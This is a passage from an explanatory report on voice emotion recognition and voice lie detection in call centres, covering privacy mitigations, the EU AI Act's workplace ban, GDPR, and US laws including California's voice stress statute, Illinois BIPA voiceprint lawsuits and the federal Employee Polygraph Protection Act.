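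If a company deletes the audio and keeps only a transcript, software can infer much less about the speaker. When *HearSay Benchmark* gave models transcripts instead of recordings, their accuracy at guessing personal attributes fell below chance, perhaps partly because the models declined to guess. But transcripts can still reveal a lot, as Kintsugi's results for depression showed, and a customer may mention an illness.

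The company would have to delete more than the sound file. The numerical voice descriptions left over from diarization could help to recognise the same person on another call, and the emotion score may remain in the customer's file.

A company that wants recordings for training staff could replace the caller's voice with a synthetic one reading the transcript. Peng and colleagues' experiment with such recordings suggests that this removes much of the information that can be inferred from the original recording, but they didn't test whether anyone could still identify the speaker. Names and account numbers would remain unless the company removed them.

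Developers can train a model to refuse questions about a speaker's health or income, and *VoxSafeBench* measures how often models refuse. *HearSay Benchmark* found serious privacy risks in open models that lacked this training, and weaknesses in closed models too. Refusals offer some protection when a curious employee uses a chatbot, but a company that wants this information can choose a model that will provide it.

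## What does the law allow?

In the European Union, a call centre may use software to detect anger in its customers' voices but not its employees'. The United States has no national law on emotion recognition. Companies there face older laws on lie detectors, wiretapping and biometric data, and it is often unclear how these apply to an emotion score.

### The European ban

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include the sound of the voice. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned the sale and use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

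The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for the ban: employees and students have less power than their employers and schools, and emotion recognition has limited reliability, specificity and generalisability. Barrett and colleagues used those three criteria, and a fourth, to assess facial expressions.

Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission explained how it reads the law in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines, which aren't binding, interpret "workplace" broadly to cover virtual workspaces, contractors, volunteers and job applicants. On that reading, an employer in the EU couldn't use a product such as iOCO's AuthentIQ to infer applicants' emotions. A vendor also can't avoid the ban by saying that its software detects an angry "attitude" rather than an emotion. Software may report that an agent raised her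 voice, since that only describes the sound, but it may not conclude that she is angry.

The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers treatment with certified medical devices, and doesn't let an employer monitor general stress or wellbeing. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. For example, an employer could measure the stress of someone operating a dangerous machine, but couldn't use the result to judge that person's work.

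The Commission adds that software to detect burnout or depression among employees remains illegal. By that reading, an employer couldn't run Kintsugi's published models on its staff's calls. But in the same guidelines, the Commission says that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition. Depression is an illness, and Kintsugi trained its models to predict questionnaire scores, so a vendor could argue that the ban doesn't cover these models.

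### Agents, customers and transcripts

In one of its examples, the Commission considers it illegal for a call centre to track its employees' anger from their voices, but not to track customers' anger or impatience, for instance to help employees cope with difficult calls.

The Commission also allows employers to analyse an agent's emotions for training, if the results are not shared with human resources staff and cannot affect the agent's assessment, promotion or working relationship. The legal basis for this is weak because the Act itself mentions only medical and safety reasons, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject the Commission's view. It is also hard to keep the results from affecting assessments, because the supervisor who coaches an agent often assesses them too.

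Text-only analysis falls outside the ban because written words are not biometric data. The Commission gives the example of software that analyses the style of an article. A manager could therefore receive a negativity score based on an agent's emails, but not one based on the agent's tone of voice. Call transcripts are less straightforward because software has to process the agent's voice to produce them. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, says it is unclear whether the ban covers a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions.

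For some workers, a separate EU directive closes the gap for text. It forbids digital labour platforms, which assign jobs to people through an app or website, from using automated systems to process personal data about workers' emotional or psychological state, whether the data comes from the voice or from words. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It would protect a freelance agent who gets calls through such a platform, but not an ordinary call-centre employee.

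### What companies owe customers

Since 2 August 2026, organisations in the EU that use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it, according to the European Commission. The law firm Pinsent Masons says they must do so clearly, and no later than the first interaction or exposure. A notice such as "This call may be recorded for quality and training" would probably not be enough, since it doesn't mention emotions.

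The Commission's draft guidance would have required notice even for analysis after the call, like Budapest Bank's, according to McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations*. The Commission adopted the final version on 20 July 2026, as TrustArc's *AI Act* (2026) reports. Notice doesn't legalise a banned use, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* points out, so a call centre that scores its agents' anger breaks the law even if it tells them.

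Outside workplaces and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check their data, document how the system works, and make sure it is accurate enough and that people can oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then, such as an emotion detector first sold in November 2027, have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

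Some uses on customers may already be illegal. The Act bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. A lender that used distress scores to sell ruinous loans to people in financial trouble might break that rule. A shop that used the scores to choose which advertisement to play probably wouldn't break it, because the harm would be too small.

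The GDPR also applies. The Hungarian authority fined Budapest Bank under it three years before the AI Act's ban took effect. Even if the AI Act lets a company analyse its customers' emotions, the company needs a valid legal basis under the GDPR.

### Lie detectors in Europe

The AI Act doesn't ban polygraphs and similar tools for police, migration, asylum or border authorities, but classes them as high-risk. Other EU and national laws determine whether these authorities may use them at all. The deadline for complying is 2 August 2030 for systems that an authority already has when the high-risk rules begin. The duty to inform people about emotion recognition doesn't apply when the law permits its use to detect or investigate crime.

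The rules on police lie detectors don't cover a private insurer that screens claims, but its software could still count as emotion recognition, because the definition includes intentions as well as emotions. The insurer would then have to tell claimants about the software, and the high-risk duties would apply later. A company such as Clearspeed, which says its software measures "risk" and doesn't understand intent, might reply that its product infers neither emotions nor intentions. The Commission doesn't define "intentions", so the outcome is hard to predict.

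It is also unclear whether an employer may test its own staff for lies. The ban mentions only emotions, and the Future of Privacy Forum concludes that intentions seem to fall outside it. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority both think the ban covers intentions too. Even if they are right, a court would have to decide whether judging a past statement to be false counts as inferring an intention.

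The Act also applies only to AI, and its definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. If Layered Voice Analysis still works as its 2003 patent describes, with simple counts and fixed thresholds, its maker could argue that it isn't AI and is therefore exempt from rules that apply to a better-designed lie detector.

Britain is no longer in the EU and has no equivalent ban, although its data protection law closely resembles the GDPR. In October 2022 the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations about the risks of immature emotion analysis technology and said it had yet to see any that met data protection requirements. Companies still judge their own products, and Allianz UK has adopted Clearspeed since the warning.

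### California's lie-detector law

In May 1978, experts told a California legislative committee that people are often under stress for reasons other than lying, and that voice stress analysers would wrongly classify this stress as deception. The state then passed Penal Code section 637.3, which prohibits the use of "voice prints or other voice stress patterns" to judge whether a person's statements are true, unless that person has given express written consent in advance. Anyone harmed can sue for actual losses or $1,000, whichever is greater. Police officers on duty are exempt, so the law wouldn't stop detectives from using a CVSA on a suspect such as Michael Crowe.

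Customers have tried to use the law against companies that identify callers by voice. In *Balanzar v. Fidelity Brokerage Services, LLC* (2023), investor Cecelia Lahr sued in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California over Fidelity's MyVoice system, which compares a caller's voice with a stored voiceprint. Lahr argued that this comparison tests whether callers are telling the truth about who they are.

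Judge Gonzalo Curiel disagreed, holding that the law covers voice analysis only when its purpose is lie detection. He compared MyVoice to a passcode because it works on ordinary conversation and doesn't require the caller to claim anything. He dismissed the claim in February 2023 but allowed Lahr to amend it.

He also rejected several of Fidelity's other arguments at that early stage, which should worry companies that do use lie detectors. The contract's choice of Massachusetts law didn't block the claim. He left the question of whether accepting a long customer agreement amounts to written consent for later evidence. Each call that a system examines could be a separate violation. An insurer that ran a voice lie detector once on each of 10,000 Californian claimants without written consent could therefore face claims of at least $10 million.

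The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took the same approach in *Turner v. Nuance Communications, Inc.* (2024). Customers of Chase bank sued Nuance, whose software recognises callers by voice. They said that Chase had asked them yes-or-no questions and that Nuance had checked whether the answers were true. The court found these allegations too vague and dismissed the lie-detector claim, again with permission to amend it.

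But the court let the customers' claims about wiretapping and secret recording go ahead. California limits when outsiders can listen in on calls without everyone's consent, and Nuance had argued that it was merely a tool of the bank. The court thought it plausible that Nuance was an outsider, because it could use the voiceprints to improve its own products. In August 2025, the same court also refused to dismiss wiretapping and recording claims against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant takes restaurant orders by phone, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). Both rulings mean only that the customers' allegations, if true, could support a claim, not that either company broke the law.

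These cases concern identification and ordering food, but they suggest how a court might treat emotion scores. A vendor that only measures anger probably doesn't violate section 637.3, because it doesn't judge whether anyone is telling the truth. It could still face a wiretapping claim, especially if, like Mattersight, it used one client's calls to build a product for others.

Part of California's wiretapping law covers only the contents of a communication. Nuance argued that it analysed only the characteristics of a voice, but the argument failed because the customers alleged that it also analysed their choice of words and grammar. A vendor that used only sound could make the argument more convincingly, although it would still need consent to record a confidential call. In the EU, by contrast, a vendor avoids the workplace ban by ignoring the sound.

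### Is an emotion score a voiceprint?

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act protects voiceprints, fingerprints and other biometric identifiers. Before a company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing, explain why it wants the data and how long it will keep it, and get a written release. People can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. *From Timeclocks to AI Notetakers*, published by Mondaq, lists tools that infer emotions from tone of voice among the common targets of lawsuits under the act.

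The act doesn't mention emotions, so a customer has to show that the software created a voiceprint. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation* (2022), a customer sued over an AI system that took drive-through orders. Judge Charles Norgle wrote that pitch, volume or duration alone is not a voiceprint, because it cannot uniquely identify a person. He still let the main claim proceed. The customer had alleged that the system measured these features together and recognised returning customers, and in the judge's view, the act covers a voiceprint that could identify someone even if the company never uses it to do so.

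By this reasoning, an emotion score alone is very unlikely to be a voiceprint, since "anger: 0.8" could describe thousands of callers. But the software calculates other numbers before it produces the score, such as those from diarization. If a company could use these to recognise the caller next time, it might need a written release, even if it only wanted to know whether the caller was angry.

A 2026 ruling in a case against Meta increases that risk. Natalie Delgado, a Facebook user in Illinois, alleges that Meta collected her voiceprint without proper consent when she used the audio features of Facebook and Messenger. Meta replied that it had only recordings and never used them to identify her. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, Judge Susan Illston refused to decide the case in Meta's favour before trial because Delgado had evidence that Meta could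 link recordings to users. She declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint. In July she refused Meta permission to appeal immediately, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026).

This reasoning has a limit. An earlier ruling in *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* describes a federal appeals case that Meta won because the "face signatures" it computed from photographs couldn't identify anyone. A call-centre vendor that deleted its intermediate numbers and kept only the emotion score might use the same defence, but it would have to explain why the numbers couldn't have identified anyone before it deleted them.

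A new case against Walmart could test the question more directly. In a complaint filed on 4 August 2026, two Illinois customers, Carol Krupke and Jeanne Thomas, allege that Walmart's phone system creates voiceprints of callers and performs "emotional tracking", using speech patterns, modulation and volume to judge how frustrated or urgent a caller is. TechRepublic's *Walmart Accused of Creating Voiceprints From Customer Service Calls* (2026) reports that callers heard a message saying their voice might be recorded for business purposes, including fraud prevention. The case could end without a decision on emotion scores, because the customers could win or lose on the voiceprints alone. Another customer, Amber Smith, filed a separate complaint about Walmart's voiceprints in July, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1622* (2026).

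Krupke says she called Walmart three times. Under an earlier court ruling, each collection could have counted as a separate violation, but since 2024 repeated collections from the same person by the same method have counted as one. A company that negligently collected voiceprints from 100,000 callers could still owe $100 million. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the 2024 limit to older cases that were still pending, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Seventh Circuit Reins In BIPA Exposure*.

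Bank customers may have no claim, because the act exempts financial institutions covered by federal privacy law. In August 2026 a federal appeals court extended the exemption to Nuance, which supplied voice identification to the broker Charles Schwab, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026). Another appeals court reached a similar result for a different voice-authentication vendor in May, according to Mealey's *3rd Circuit Panel Affirms Dismissal Of BIPA Voiceprint Class Action* (2026). The man who phoned his bank would therefore have less protection in Illinois than if he had phoned Walmart, although he probably told the bank far more sensitive things. A vendor of emotion scores would have to show that its own service qualifies for the exemption.

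### Lie detectors at work in the United States

American employees have much clearer protection against lie detectors than against emotion scores. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting that staff or job applicants take a lie-detector test. It names voice stress analysers and also covers similar devices used to give an opinion about someone's honesty.

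The act has exceptions for some security and pharmaceutical companies, and for investigations into losses such as theft, but these permit only polygraphs. Under strict conditions, a shop investigating stolen stock may ask an employee to take a polygraph test, but not a CVSA test. Government employers are exempt from the act, so California's prisons and police forces could test job applicants with the CVSA.

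A private American employer would probably break this law by using a hiring product that rates applicants' honesty from their voices, but probably not by using one that rates only their enthusiasm. The evidence for the enthusiasm rating could be just as poor, and an applicant could lose the job because of either rating.

### One product in three cities

A hypothetical retailer uses the same software in its call centres in Dublin, Los Angeles and Chicago. The software can analyse the voices and words of both callers and agents, and its vendor claims it can also detect lies. The table shows the main rules for Dublin and Los Angeles. The GDPR applies to every use in Dublin. The Los Angeles column assumes that everyone has agreed to the recording and to the vendor's access.

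| Use | Dublin | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Show the agent a caller's anger score | Legal with notice; high-risk duties due from December 2027 | Probably legal |
| Show a supervisor the agent's anger score | Banned | Probably legal |
| Show the agent their own score, for training only | Allowed by the guidelines, but not by the Act's wording | Probably legal |
| Rate the agent's written messages | Outside the ban | Probably legal |
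| Judge whether a caller is lying | Probably legal with notice | Needs the caller's written consent |
| Judge whether an agent is lying | Disputed | Banned by federal law |

In Chicago, the federal ban on testing the agent for lies also applies. The legality of the other uses depends mainly on whether the software creates a voiceprint. If it does, the retailer needs a written release from the caller or agent concerned, whatever the score is used for.

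The Dublin call centre could have a problem if its phone system mixes both voices into one track, because software meant for the caller could then score the agent too. The Commission accepts that systems aimed at the public, such as those that detect aggression in a football stadium, will sometimes also pick up employees. It considers them legal if the operator tries to avoid this and ensures that employees don't suffer for it. A call centre would find it hard to argue that the problem is unavoidable, since it could record the two voices on separate channels and analyse only the caller's.

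The retailer could also rank its agents by how angry their callers sound. This wouldn't involve inferring the agents' emotions, so the wording of the ban doesn't seem to cover it. But an agent who handles complaints would look worse than one who takes orders, and errors in the callers' scores would affect the agents' pay or promotion. The GDPR might still restrict such a ranking, as it did when Budapest Bank used voice analysis to measure its agents' performance.

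### Too narrow or too broad?

The main objection to the EU's ban is that it doesn't cover customers. The scientific reasons for the ban apply equally to them, because the software is no more reliable for callers. The argument about unequal power also applies to many customers, since a claimant waiting for an insurance payment can hardly refuse a phone screening. In a joint opinion quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, Europe's data protection authorities called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted a general ban, with exceptions for certain health and research purposes.

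The ban could also be narrower than it looks. Unlike the GDPR's definition of biometric data, the AI Act's doesn't require that the data can identify someone. The Commission prefers the AI Act's definition, but according to the Act's preamble, the concept should be read in light of the GDPR. If a court required identification, many emotion detectors would fall outside the ban, because they can recognise anger without being able to identify the speaker.

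Leaving out text is easier to defend as a way to keep the rule clear than as a way to prevent harm. Software that analyses only words can also misjudge speakers of a dialect, as Dorn and colleagues found with tweets. An employee marked down by such software has the same complaint as one marked down for their tone of voice.

The ban also covers some uses that employees might want. Some respondents in Corvite and colleagues' survey saw a benefit in support for struggling staff, yet the Commission rules out general stress monitoring even if the employee agrees to it. It also rules out monitoring the mood of video meetings to prevent conflicts. This strictness is probably justified, because employees find it hard to refuse a request from their employer, and an employer who wants to know how they are can ask them. A voluntary tool that shows its results only to the employee would do less harm,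 and the Act would be clearer if its text permitted such tools instead of leaving this to the guidelines.

A different complaint about the American laws is that people use them against technology they weren't written for. Bloomberg Law's *New Class Action Complaints Target Voice Authentication Security* points out that plaintiffs have used a law against secret lie detection to sue over systems that protect customers' accounts. Meta similarly argues that under Illinois law a recording shouldn't count as a voiceprint just because a company has the means to convert it into one, according to MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026). If every such recording counted, companies could need a written release for almost any call they store. But if the law applied only after a company had identified someone, the company could build up the means to recognise millions of callers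 without asking any of them.
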